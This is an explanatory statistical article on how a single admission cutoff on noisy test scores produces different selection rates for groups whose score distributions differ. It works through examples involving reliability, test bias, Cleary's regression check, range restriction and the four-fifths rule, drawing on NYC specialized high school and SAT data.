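# Admission cutoffs on noisy test scores when groups' score distributions differ

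## Why one cutoff admits different shares of different groups

An admission cutoff is the lowest test score that a college, school or employer accepts, and everyone who scores at or above it gets in. When two groups of applicants have different score distributions, a single cutoff admits a larger share of one group than of the other, even if the people applying it don't know who belongs to which group. A modest difference between the groups' averages can produce a large difference in the shares admitted, because a selective cutoff is well above both averages, where few people score.

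New York City has a well-known example. Eight of its public high schools admit students on one exam, the Specialized High Schools Admissions Test. According to NYC Public Schools' *Specialized High Schools*, officials work down the list of scores from the top and give each student the first school on that student's list of preferences that still has a seat. A school's cutoff is then the score of the last student to get in: 561 at Stuyvesant High School for ninth-grade entry in 2026, and 495 at the Brooklyn Latin School. (A summer program, Discovery, gives some low-income students who miss the cutoff another way in.)

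*Data Shows Significantly Low Black Student Admissions at Elite New York City* (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026) reports that 26,123 eighth-graders took the test for that year. Of the 4,504 Black test-takers, 140 (3.1 percent) received an offer. The schools made 4,023 offers in total, according to Jones's *Specialized High Schools Admissions Rigged Against Students of Color* (2026), so about 18 percent of all the other test-takers received one. At Stuyvesant, which has the highest cutoff, 3 of 777 offers went to Black students and 21 to Latino students. Gould's *Councilmembers make new push to improve diversity at NYC specialized high schools* (2026) describes a proposal by two council members to stop using the test as the sole criterion at five of the eight schools.

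### Two bell curves and a line

On many tests, a chart of the number of applicants at each score looks roughly like a bell, with a hump in the middle and thin tails on both sides. Statisticians call the idealized version of this shape the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. It is completely determined by its mean, which is the average score and the location of the peak, and its standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. About 68 percent of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean, which leaves roughly 16 percent more than one standard deviation above it. Only about 2 percent lies more than two standard deviations above it.

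A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the mean. On a test with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, a score of 130 has a z-score of 2. The share of people above a given z-score is the same for every normal distribution, so if a group's scores are normally distributed, the cutoff's z-score within that group determines what share of the group clears it.

When the scores of groups A and B follow bell curves of equal width, the share of each group admitted is the area under its curve to the right of the cutoff. If B's mean is slightly lower than A's, a cutoff above both means admits a smaller share of B, even though the curves mostly overlap, because the cutoff is more standard deviations above B's mean than above A's. Real score distributions only approximate a bell curve, and the fit is often worst far out in the tails, where selective cutoffs lie.

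### Types, scores and a running example

An applicant's *type*, written T, is their true qualification, which nobody observes directly. Their *score*, written S, is their type plus a random error called *noise*, so S = T + noise. The noise represents effects such as lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep, or an exam that happened to cover what the applicant had revised, and it averages zero. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, model college admission this way, with normally distributed types in each group and normally distributed exam noise. They call the cutoff a threshold, as does most of the research literature.

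The running example has two groups of equal size, A and B. Types are measured on a scale where A's mean is 0. B's mean is −0.5, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. Test error has standard deviation 0.5 in both groups, and the college admits everyone who scores 1 or more.

Scores vary more than types because they include noise. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up when the sources are independent, so the variance of scores within each group is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the standard deviation is about 1.12. The test's *reliability*, the share of that variance that comes from differences in type, is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The cutoff has a z-score of 0.89 in A and 1.34 in B, so the college admits 18.6 percent of A's applicants and 9.0 percent of B's. These shares are the groups' *selection rates*. B's rate is a little under half of A's, although about a third of B's applicants outscore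 the average applicant from A.

In this example, equally qualified applicants have the same chance of admission whichever group they come from. An applicant of type 1 gets in half the time, because the error is as likely to push the score up as down. An applicant of type 0 gets in about 2% of the time. The groups' selection rates differ because B has fewer applicants with high types. Kannan and colleagues show that an employer who knows the groups' averages may later treat equally qualified graduates differently depending on their group.

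The college's rule is *group-blind*, meaning it does not use an applicant's group, so everyone faces the same cutoff. A *group-aware* rule uses the group to estimate type, to set the cutoff, or both. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give an example from criminal justice. Among defendants with comparable records, women generally go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the danger women pose. Some places, including Wisconsin, therefore use sex-specific risk tools. A judge could use these tools and still apply the same cutoff for estimated risk to everyone.

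A college can set its cutoff in advance, as in the running example, or rank applicants and let the cutoff fall where the seats run out, as in New York. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, compared the two approaches for 100 candidates and 10 places when the strength of the pool changes undetected. Ranking captured 96 percent of the true quality that a perfectly informed selector would have captured. With a cutoff set in advance, that share fell from 85 to 64 percent, mostly because places went unfilled. Both approaches apply one cutoff to all of a year's applicants, so the comparison between groups works the same way, except that under ranking a change in one group's scores also moves the cutoff for the other.

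### Type, test error and test bias

In the running example, the groups differ only in their types. The amount of random error in the test can also differ between groups, and the test can have a systematic *bias*, meaning that it scores one group too low (or too high) at every level of qualification. The table changes one thing at a time for group B and keeps group A and the cutoff of 1 fixed.

| What is different about B | Mean type in B | Test error in B (standard deviation) | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B |
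|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Type (the running example) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 18.6% | 9.0% |
| Test error | 0 | 1.0 | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| Test bias: every score 0.5 too low | 0 | 0.5 | 18.6% | 9.0% |

The rows for type and for bias have the same selection rates and the same score distribution for B, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.12. A college that sees only scores cannot tell whether B's applicants are less prepared or the test understates their preparation. It needs other evidence, such as how students with equal scores perform later. New York's offer counts cannot be used to tell which explanation is right either.

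Anyone who knows the size of a bias can remove it by adding the missing half point back to every B score. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, dismissed constant bias as inconsequential for this reason. That seems right for an evaluator who knows each applicant's group and makes the correction. Under a group-blind cutoff nobody makes it, and in the table the bias halves B's chances. Kannan and colleagues assume that there is no bias, but they note that if there were, students who got through despite it would probably have higher types than their scores suggest, and a sensible employer would take that into account.

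Test error is harder to repair. Doubling B's error raises B's selection rate, because the cutoff is above the peak of B's score distribution and a wider distribution puts more people past it. Many of the extra admissions are due to luck, though. The average type among those admitted is 0.92 in B, compared with 1.29 in A.

The direction reverses if the college knows how noisy the test is and admits on its best estimate of type. This estimate lies between the applicant's score and the group's average, and is closer to the average when the score carries less information. In the table's row for test error, an A applicant with a score of 1 has an estimated type of 0.8. A B applicant needs a score of 1.6 to reach the same estimate, and only 12.9 percent of B score that high. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) proves the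 general result for a college that admits fewer than half its applicants. Even when two groups have the same distribution of types and the college corrects for any known bias, the group with noisier information is under-represented, and its admitted members have lower average skill, because the college fails to identify many of that group's best applicants.

A noisier test can hurt or help a group, depending on whether the college applies its cutoff to raw scores or to estimates. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, similarly find that less noise always yields a better selected group when the selection rate is fixed. If the cutoff is fixed instead, more noise can raise the average quality of those selected, even as the total harm from mistakes increases.

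In *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), error differs between groups because colleges may judge applicants from some backgrounds more accurately than others. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) raises the possibility that the wording of questions on the SAT, a widely used American college entrance exam, makes white students' scores more informative. Question wording could also bias the scores, so one flaw in a test may belong in two rows of the table.

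Paid preparation is hard to classify for a similar reason. Garg and colleagues cite a finding that 78 percent of high-income students use a test preparation service, against 8 percent of lower-income students. Preparation changes students' types if it teaches things that matter in college, but if it only teaches the test, it biases scores in favor of those who can pay. Garg and colleagues also cite an estimate that for every ten poor students who score as college-ready on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither exam. The bell curves describe only applicants, so they leave out those five.

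### Where differences in type come from

The model takes differences in type as given when people apply, and neither explains nor justifies them. Kannan and colleagues say their fairness goals aim to stop inequity from spreading further and do not try to correct what happened earlier. They list unequal access to primary education, family support and enrichment activities among the reasons groups reach the end of high school with different levels of preparation.

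*The achievement gaps in NYC's public schools, stat by stat* (Hong, 2026) reports that the English pass rate among white elementary-school students is 25 percentage points higher than among Black students and 30 points higher than among Latino students. Black enrollment has fallen 22 percent in ten years, against 9 percent for the system as a whole, and because funding follows enrollment, schools with mostly Black students have less to spend on those who remain. Pass rates don't measure type directly, since each is itself the share of a group above a cutoff on a noisy test, and that test could also be biased. But the gaps exist years before students take the high school exam, so it is hard to attribute the difference in offers to that exam alone.

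### Origins in the economics of discrimination

The model comes from labor economics. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps published "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism", in which employers cannot see a worker's skill and rely on a fallible indicator together with what they know about the worker's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination, as distinct from the taste-based discrimination that Gary Becker had described, in which employers give up profit to avoid dealing with a group. Aigner and Cain restated Phelps's idea in the form that most later work uses. In the vocabulary above, it reads:

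estimated type = (1 − reliability) × group mean + reliability × score

In the running example, a score of 1 gives an estimate of 0.8 for an applicant from A and 0.7 for one from B. The estimates differ only because the groups' averages differ.

Economists already disagreed in 1977 about whether this counts as discrimination. Aigner and Cain thought it was not discrimination in the economic sense if the averages really differ and employers pay each group in line with its average productivity. They conceded that a Black worker would then earn less than an equally able white worker, because employers cannot observe ability directly and use the group average to estimate it. They attributed real differences in average skill to "premarket discrimination", mainly in schooling, and added that paying by expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy. They were more troubled by tests that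 are less reliable for Black applicants. In their most extreme case, both groups have the same distribution of ability, the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for Black workers, and employers hire only people whose expected ability is above average. Half the white workers get jobs and none of the Black workers do. They thought this model fitted college admissions better than the labor market, and doubted that statistical theories explain most discrimination in pay.

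Other critics object to the whole approach. The sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager argued in 2020 that economists' research on discrimination misses its institutional and structural forms. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) discusses this criticism. Quartz reported that the economist William Spriggs went further and saw the concept of statistical discrimination as an example of racism creeping into economic theory. These objections mostly concern what the model leaves out and how people use it. The arithmetic of cutoffs holds whatever caused the groups to differ, but it cannot show that a gap is acceptable.

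Computer scientists took up these ideas from about 2016, as academics and journalists began to worry that algorithms for lending and criminal justice were encoding human prejudice. Corbett-Davies and Goel drew directly on Becker and Phelps to assess the formal definitions of fairness that followed. Kannan and colleagues extended the model to include hiring after admission, and Garg and colleagues extended it to cases where schools have several pieces of information about each applicant and access to the test is unequal.

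### The decisions in order

Whoever sets a cutoff first has to estimate how far apart the groups' types lie and how noisy the test is. Neither can be read directly from a list of scores. Together they determine the groups' selection rates under a common cutoff and how much the gap between those rates would change if the cutoff moved.

If the gap is too large to accept, the college needs a goal before it can pick new cutoffs. Admitting the same share of every group and giving equally qualified applicants the same chance are different goals, and they generally require different cutoffs when qualifications differ between groups. The law may forbid separate cutoffs, in which case the college has to look for ways to change the groups' admission rates without using group membership. It also has to decide whether its responsibility ends at admission, since employers will judge its graduates again,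 and it can learn from institutions that have already changed their rules. A regulator or rejected applicant sees who got in, and perhaps how they did afterwards, and must infer from that whether the groups faced the same cutoff.

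## Estimating each group's distribution and the test's error

The running example assumed that the distribution of types in each group and the size of the test's error were known. A real college starts with applicants' scores and whatever the test's publisher discloses. If it also knows each applicant's group, it can compute the average and standard deviation of each group's scores. In the example, groups A and B have average scores of 0 and −0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1.12.

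The college then has to work out how much of that spread is noise, and whether the half-point gap between the averages is a gap in type. Estimating the noise mostly requires looking up one number and using it properly. Working out whether the gap is in type is much harder, because it takes data such as college grades, which exist only for people who got in.

### Separating noise from differences in type

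Suppose every applicant takes two equally difficult versions of the test, a week apart. Types hardly change in a week and the errors are new each time, so any correlation between the two scores comes from type. This correlation is the test's reliability. The covariance of the two scores equals the variance of T, and dividing it by the variance of S gives the share of score variance that comes from type. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, notes that the correlation between the two scores was historically the first definition of reliability, and that the variance ratio follows from it.

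Publishers also report the *standard error of measurement*, which is the standard deviation of the noise in score points. The two figures are linked:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

In the running example, the test's error has a standard deviation of 1.12 × √0.2 = 0.5. Subtracting its square, 0.25, from the score variance of 1.25 leaves a variance of 1 for type.

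The *Delaware 2017 Test Analysis Report* (2017) covers the paper SAT that the state's students took that year. Total scores had a standard deviation of 187, a reliability of 0.95 and a standard error of 42 points, so types had a standard deviation of about 182. Even with such high reliability, the report's estimated chance of sorting a student into the correct performance level was only 0.81 in reading and writing and 0.79 in math, because many students are close to a boundary between levels. The SAT has since gone digital, and College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) is the place to look for current figures.

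The college should compute reliability separately for each group rather than copy the published figure, because reliability is a property of scores and not of tests (*Psychometric Methods*, 2017). With an error of 42 points, reliability is 0.97 among people whose scores have a standard deviation of 235, but 0.82 among applicants to a selective college whose scores have a standard deviation of 100. The error in points varies much less from one population to another, so the college should take that from the publisher and each group's variance from its own applicants. The error also varies along the scale, and the value near the cutoff matters most.

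This still assumes that the error is the same size in both groups. Suppose instead that types are identical in A and B but B's error is 1, as in one row of the earlier table. B's score variance is then 2. A college that assumes an error of 0.5 will attribute 1.75 of that variance to type and compute a reliability of 0.875, when the true figure is 0.5. It will then trust B's high scores far too much. Retesting a sample from each group would reveal the problem. Checking how well the answers to different questions agree within a single sitting would miss some of the error, since a bad night's sleep affects the whole paper.

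Small groups add sampling error. With 25 applicants from B, the standard error of B's average score is 0.22, nearly half the gap the college is trying to measure.

### What real score distributions look like

The average SAT score for the high school class of 2026 was 1045, up 16 points in a year, according to College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100* (2026). College Board's *2025 SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025) breaks down the scores of two million students by group.

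| Test-takers, class of 2025 | Mean score | 1200 or more | 1400 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 904 | 8% | 1% |
| Hispanic | 928 | 11% | 2% |
| White | 1077 | 30% | 7% |
| Asian | 1229 | 59% | 26% |
| All | 1029 | 25% | 7% |

The report gives no standard deviations by group, but we can estimate them if we assume each group's scores are normally distributed. A normal curve centered on 904 with 8 percent of its area at 1200 or above has a standard deviation of about 210. The same calculation for white test-takers gives about 225. The 173-point gap between the two averages is therefore about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the running example. The gap by neighborhood income is larger, with students from the poorest fifth of census tracts averaging 897 and those from the richest fifth averaging 1161.

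The bell curve fits well in the middle and less well at the ends. With a mean of 1029 and a standard deviation of 235, it predicts that about 6 percent of all test-takers score 1400 or more. The actual share was 7.5 percent, some 30,000 more students than predicted. At the bottom, 2.6 percent scored below 600, against a prediction of 3.2 percent. The scale also stops at 1600, but a curve centered on the Asian average of 1229, with the overall standard deviation, puts more than 5 percent of Asian students above that. For a cutoff far in the tail, a college does better to count the applicants above it than to rely on a fitted curve. It needs the curve mainly for questions that counting can't answer, such as how many admitted applicants were lucky.

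Who takes the test matters at least as much as the shape of the curve. In the same report, students who took the SAT only during the school day, often because their state or district tests everyone, averaged 906, while those who took it only at weekends averaged 1173. The average among a group's test-takers is a poor estimate of the whole group's average unless nearly everyone took the test.

Colleges that make scores optional face a worse version of this problem. Most four-year colleges no longer require scores but will consider them, according to the Texas Education Agency's report on the class of 2025. Suppose that in the running example everyone who scores below 0 withholds the result. The remaining scores average 0.89 in A and 0.73 in B, so the gap appears to be 0.16 instead of 0.5. The obvious sign of this problem is that many scores are missing.

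Retakes can also raise scores without any change in type. In the running example, an applicant who takes the test twice and submits the better result gains 0.28 on average. If only A's applicants can afford a second attempt, the test is in effect biased against B by that amount. Garg and colleagues cite a model by Niu and colleagues in which only one group can take the test several times.

### From a score to a best guess of type

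Once the college has a mean and a reliability for each group, it can estimate an applicant's type from their score. The best estimate is the average type of everyone in the applicant's group with that score. When types and errors are normal, these averages lie on a straight line, so the college needs only the line's slope and one point on it.

The slope of a regression line, the line that best predicts one quantity from another, is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the predictor. The noise in S is unrelated to T, so the covariance of T and S is just the variance of T. Dividing by the variance of S gives the reliability, r. The line also passes through the group's averages, and since noise averages zero, the mean score and the mean type are the same number, m. So

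E[T given S] = m + r(S − m) = r S + (1 − r) m

Aigner and Cain used this formula. In testing it is called Kelley's formula, after the statistician Truman Kelley, and its result is called the *shrinkage estimate*. For a score of 1 it gives the estimates already quoted, 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B. Types vary around these estimates with a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, slightly less than the test's error of 0.5.

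B's estimate is lower because fewer people in B have a type of 1 or more, so a larger share of those who score 1 are people of lower type whose test error raised their score.

Brennan is wary of these estimates. An applicant of type 1 scores 1 on average in either group, but the applicant's estimate averages 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B. Although the estimates are right on average among people with the same score, they are wrong on average among people of the same type, and they understate the strongest applicants most. Brennan also points out that an examinee has a separate estimate for each subgroup he or she belongs to. A woman in group B from a rural school gets one estimate as a member of B, another as a woman and a third as a rural student, and the formula doesn't determine which to use.

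If the college shrinks every applicant's score towards one overall average, the ranking stays the same and so do the admissions decisions. Shrinking scores towards each group's own average changes the ranking. For example, a B applicant who scored 1.1 has an estimate of 0.78 and falls behind an A applicant who scored 1. Applying one cutoff to these estimates therefore amounts to giving each group its own score cutoff.

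### Checking scores against later performance

All of this assumes that the test is unbiased. The usual check is to compare the later performance of people from different groups who had the same score. Researchers call this the Cleary test, after the psychologist Anne Cleary, and usually cite her 1968 journal article. Her earlier report, *Test Bias* (1966), defines a test as biased for a group if its predictions for the group's members are consistently too high or too low. In practice, a researcher fits one regression line of college grades on scores for all students, then checks whether one group's grades lie mostly above or below it.

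Cleary's data came from three racially integrated colleges. These were hard to find because administrators tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and most colleges kept no record of race. At one college, two people independently classified students from identification photographs and then checked the result against a list from the NAACP. At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At the third, in the southwest, the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. She called the test slightly biased in favor of Black students there, but drew no general conclusion from so few colleges.

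A fair test can produce the same over-prediction. Suppose that later performance in the running example is type plus some luck unrelated to the test. Students who scored 1 will then average 0.8 if they come from A and 0.7 if they come from B. A college that ignores group would predict about 0.76 for all of them, and B's students would do worse than predicted on average. The test is therefore biased in favor of B by Cleary's definition, but unbiased by the definition used earlier, since people of equal type get equal scores on average. Both definitions are reasonable, but they agree only if the test is perfectly reliable or the groups have the same average type.

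A little algebra connects the two. If the test understates everyone in B by a fixed amount, B's estimates all rise by that amount, and so

test bias against B = B's lead in later performance at equal scores + (1 − reliability) × score gap

Performance here is on the same scale as type. In the running example, the last term is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The table shows the formula's results for different explanations of the same score gap.

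| B's mean type | How much the test understates B | B's later performance compared with A's, at the same score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 lower |
| −0.4 | 0.1 | equal |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 higher |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 higher |

The score gap is the same in every row, so it cannot be used to distinguish these explanations. Later performance can be used in principle, but the Cleary test checks whether the groups have identical regression lines, and the lines are identical when the admission test understates B slightly. The less reliable the admission test, the larger the understatement that the Cleary test misses.

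### What recent studies found

In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) studied 14,620 students who entered several of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges (the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) between 2017 and 2023, excluding 2020. Among students of similar race, sex and family income, those with a perfect SAT score earned a first-year grade average 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those who scored 1200. A comparable difference in high school grades, between a 4.0 and a 3.2 average, predicted a difference of less than 0.1. Students who had not submitted a score did about as well as those who scored 1291.

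The study reports that scores show "no calibration bias", meaning that they don't underpredict the grades of less advantaged students. That is a fair description, but the groups' results differ. At an SAT score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools earned grades 0.03 lower than others, a difference that could be due to chance. First-generation students earned grades 0.07 lower. Black, Hispanic and Native students, whom the study groups together as underrepresented minorities, earned grades 0.11 lower, about a quarter of a standard deviation of first-year grades.

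Unreliability accounts for little of that last figure. With a reliability of 0.95 and a score gap of 173 points, the formula's last term is 9 points, or about 0.01 of a grade point. Even a reliability of 0.8 would explain only about 0.04 of a grade point. Taken literally, the formula would then mean that these students' SAT scores are some 90 points too high. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because it assumes that enrolled students with equal scores differ only in type. All of them applied before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions. If colleges asked for stronger essays or recommendations from other applicants with the same score, those applicants would probably earn better grades even if the test were fair. Money worries or unfamiliar surroundings could also lower first-year grades.

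The slopes also differ. An extra 100 SAT points went with 0.08 more grade points for first-generation students and 0.11 more for other students. In the model, a flatter line means either that scores are noisier in that group or that grades depend less on type. A 2020 University of California task force report, quoted by Garg and colleagues, found that scores predicted better for underrepresented groups. The two studies cover very different students, and a college can't safely assume that either result holds for its own applicants.

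Studies of broader populations are also less favorable to tests. Elaine Allensworth, who co-authored a 2020 study of Chicago public school students, told The Brown Daily Herald (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024) that high school grades predicted college graduation more strongly and consistently than ACT scores did. Her study followed a general population of high school students from before any college had selected them. Friedman and colleagues see a pattern in which test scores are more predictive at more selective colleges, and suggest that grade inflation may be part of the reason, since so many strong applicants now have averages close to 4.0.

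Comparisons between colleges are weaker evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Higher Standards, Higher Completion Rates* (2026) finds that four-year colleges whose entrants score higher tend to have higher completion rates. But those colleges may also be richer, and the comparison can't show whether two students with the same score at one college do equally well.

### When the outcome data mislead

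A college sees grades only for the students it enrolled, and this *range restriction* makes a test look less useful than it is. Suppose that later performance in group A is type plus luck, where luck has a standard deviation of 1. Scores and performance have a correlation of 0.63 across all applicants, but only 0.35 among those who scored 1 or more, because their scores vary less. The regression line of performance on score is the same for both, so regression lines are safer to compare than correlations.

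Cleary describes a case from Georgia's state university system in which correcting for range restriction reversed the result. The spread of SAT scores at the Black colleges was about half that at the white colleges. Before the correction, the correlations between scores and freshman grades were higher for non-Black women than for Black women, with no significant difference among men. After it, the correlations were significantly higher for Black students.

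The line is distorted if the college selects on more than the score. A student admitted with a low score usually had other strengths. If those strengths also help in college, admitted low scorers will do better than their scores suggest, and the line will be too flat. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this, citing work by the economist Jesse Rothstein, and argue that their comparison between groups remains valid if the other factors are related to scores in the same way in every group. Race-conscious admissions would probably violate that condition. The best remedy is outcome data for people the current rule would reject, for instance from years when the cutoff was lower.

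The outcome measure can also be flawed. Cleary discusses a 1963 study by Clark and Plotkin, who suggested that the SAT might not predict success for Black students at integrated colleges. They gave grades from every college the same weight, although stronger students may have gone to more demanding colleges and earned lower grades there.

Bias in the outcome is a bigger problem than noise. Corbett-Davies and Goel call it label bias, and their main example is arrests. Police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offense, so a model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. College grades could have the same flaw. In the last row of the table above, the groups have identical types and the test understates B by 0.5. If instructors also mark B's students down by 0.5, their recorded grades at equal scores will be 0.1 below A's,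 as in the first row, where the test is fair and B really is less prepared. No statistical analysis of those scores and grades can separate the two cases. Anonymous marking might separate them, and so might an outcome that instructors don't control. For similar reasons, people who build risk tools for courts often predict arrests for violent crime, where they expect less bias in who gets arrested.

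## Calculating admission rates and gaps under a common cutoff

A group's selection rate under a common cutoff depends only on the distribution of its scores, so a college can calculate what share of each group it will admit without knowing whether the score gap reflects a difference in type or a biased test. The cause of the gap matters only when the college wants to know how well qualified the admitted students are.

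### The selection rate

Suppose a group's scores are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the cutoff is c. An applicant gets in if their score is at least c, which is the same as having a z-score of at least (c − m)/σ. Statisticians write Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a z-score of z, so

selection rate = 1 − Φ((c − m)/σ)

In the running example, σ is 1.118 for both groups, so the cutoff of 1 has a z-score of 0.894 in A and 1.342 in B. Φ at these z-scores is 0.814 in A and 0.910 in B, which gives the selection rates quoted earlier, 18.6 and 9.0 percent. In a spreadsheet, 1-NORM.DIST(1, -0.5, 1.118, TRUE) gives B's rate. An easy mistake is to use the standard deviation of types, which would give 15.9 and 6.7 percent.

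The *selection-rate ratio* is the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, here 0.48. Group B has half the applicants and about a third of the places. The table shows the same calculation for other cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 81.4% | 67.3% | 0.83 | 14.2 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 32.7% | 0.65 | 17.3 |
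| 1 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.48 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.36% | 0.09% | 0.24 | 0.3 |

The ratio of B's admission rate to A's falls steadily as the cutoff rises, but the difference between the rates does not. It peaks at 17.7 points when the cutoff is −0.25, halfway between the two groups' averages, and then shrinks as both groups' admission rates approach zero. The gap can look larger in rejection rates. At a cutoff of −1, the college rejects 33 percent of B and 19 percent of A, even though the admission ratio is 0.83. Someone who says that a gap has grown or shrunk should say which measure they mean.

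### Why the ratio falls as selection gets tougher

Dividing the height of B's curve by the height of A's gives the number of B applicants for each A applicant at a given score s. With the numbers of the running example, this simplifies to

B applicants per A applicant at score s = e^(−0.1 − 0.4s)

There are 0.90 B applicants for each A applicant at a score of 0, 0.61 at a score of 1, and 0.41 at a score of 2. Each extra point multiplies the figure by 0.67. The figure falls because a normal curve drops by a larger proportion per point the further it is from its mean, and at any score above both means, B's curve is further from its mean than A's. The selection-rate ratio is an average of these figures over all scores above the cutoff, so it is lower than the figure at the cutoff and falls as the cutoff rises.

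Fox and Hill (2021), in *A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits*, prove that for any two different normal distributions, one group's selection rate becomes negligible compared with the other's as the cutoff rises. This need not hold for other bell-like shapes. For two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and fatter tails, the ratio of the two rates can level off. In Fox and Hill's example, the lower group's rate stays at about 0.37 of the higher group's, however high the cutoff.

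Real scores seem to behave more like the normal case, at least over the range most colleges care about. In College Board's figures for the class of 2025, Black test-takers' rate of meeting the cutoff is 0.27 times white test-takers' rate at 1200 and about 0.14 times at 1400, a drop too large to be due to rounding.

### When one group's types are more spread out

So far, types have had a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Suppose instead that B's standard deviation is 1.1 or 1.2, while B's average is still −0.5 and the test error is unchanged. The table shows B's admission rate divided by A's.

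| Cutoff | B's types have SD 1.0 | SD 1.1 | SD 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 1.55 |

If B's standard deviation is 1.2, its admission rate exceeds A's at cutoffs above about 3.1, although its average is half a point lower. As the cutoff rises, the half-point becomes small relative to the distance from the cutoff to either mean, and that distance is fewer standard deviations in the group with more variable scores. Fox and Hill prove that this group always has the higher admission rate once the cutoff is high enough, whatever the averages.

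The cutoff at which B overtakes A can be very high. Only about 3 in 1,000 applicants score above 3.1, and if B's standard deviation is 1.1, B does not overtake A until the cutoff reaches 6.2, a score almost no one gets. But the extra spread changes the ratio at much lower cutoffs. At a cutoff of 2, for example, increasing B's standard deviation by a tenth raises it from 0.34 to 0.52.

Fox and Hill give an example in which even smaller differences add up. One group has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 11. The second group makes up 79 percent of the top 0.1 percent. Fox and Hill give 82 percent, which is its share of the top 0.05 percent. Its share of the top 0.1 percent would be 58 percent if only the means differed and 73 percent if only the standard deviations differed.

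They also reprint SAT results by sex for about 1.8 million students who took the version introduced in 2016. Men were over-represented in the top two and bottom two bands, as expected if men's scores are more spread out. Adding up the bands shows the effect of the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Men at or above it | Women at or above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 64.5% | 61.5% | 0.95 |
| 1200 | 30.0% | 24.9% | 0.83 |
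| 1400 | 7.6% | 5.2% | 0.69 |

About 100,000 more women than men took the test, so some of the gap may come from who chose to take it.

Wensink, Ahrenfeldt and Möller (2020) warn in *Variability Matters* that one can't tell much from a mean alone about the share of a group that crosses a threshold, and that it takes more data to estimate a spread reliably than a mean. With 200 applicants from B, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 5 percent of the estimate. The standard deviations of B's scores in the first two columns of the table above differ by only 8 percent, so a college could easily mistake one case for the other and be badly wrong about the ratio at a cutoff of 2 or 3.

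### Filling a fixed number of seats

Most colleges start with a number of seats and need the cutoff that fills them. If there are n_A applicants from A and n_B from B, the college needs the c that solves

n_A × (selection rate in A at c) + n_B × (selection rate in B at c) = number of seats

No formula gives c directly, but the left side always falls as c rises, so trial and error works quickly. Suppose there are 500 applicants from each group and 100 seats. A cutoff of 1 admits 138 people and a cutoff of 2 admits 25, so c lies between them. A cutoff of 1.5 admits 63 and 1.25 admits 95, both too few, so c is slightly below 1.25. It is 1.22, which admits 69 people from A and 31 from B.

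If only half of those admitted are likely to enroll, the college should solve for 200 offers instead, and the cutoff falls to 0.71.

Once the scores are in, the college can rank the applicants and admit the top 100. The calculation is for planning, and for colleges that announce a cutoff before they see the scores. With these figures, the number admitted varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9, so a cutoff meant to admit 100 people could easily admit 85 or 115.

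### The four-fifths rule

The best-known benchmark for the selection-rate ratio is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines on hiring tests that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest rate among the groups, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". The rule has never been a legal definition of discrimination, and the US government's personnel office has removed the guidelines from its own regulations (OPM, 2026), but the ratio is still a useful measure. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, generalize the rule by requiring one group's rate to be at least γ times the other's. Setting γ to 0.8 gives the four-fifths rule, and setting it to 1 requires equal selection rates.

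At a cutoff of 1, the running example has a ratio of 0.48, far below the required 0.8. Lowering the cutoff to −0.84 raises the ratio to 0.8. The college would then admit 77 percent of A and 62 percent of B, or about 70 percent of all applicants, five times as many as at a cutoff of 1. If the college can't admit that many, it can pass with a common cutoff only if the groups' scores move closer together. At a cutoff of 1, B's average would have to rise from −0.5 to −0.17, closing two-thirds of the gap between the groups' averages.

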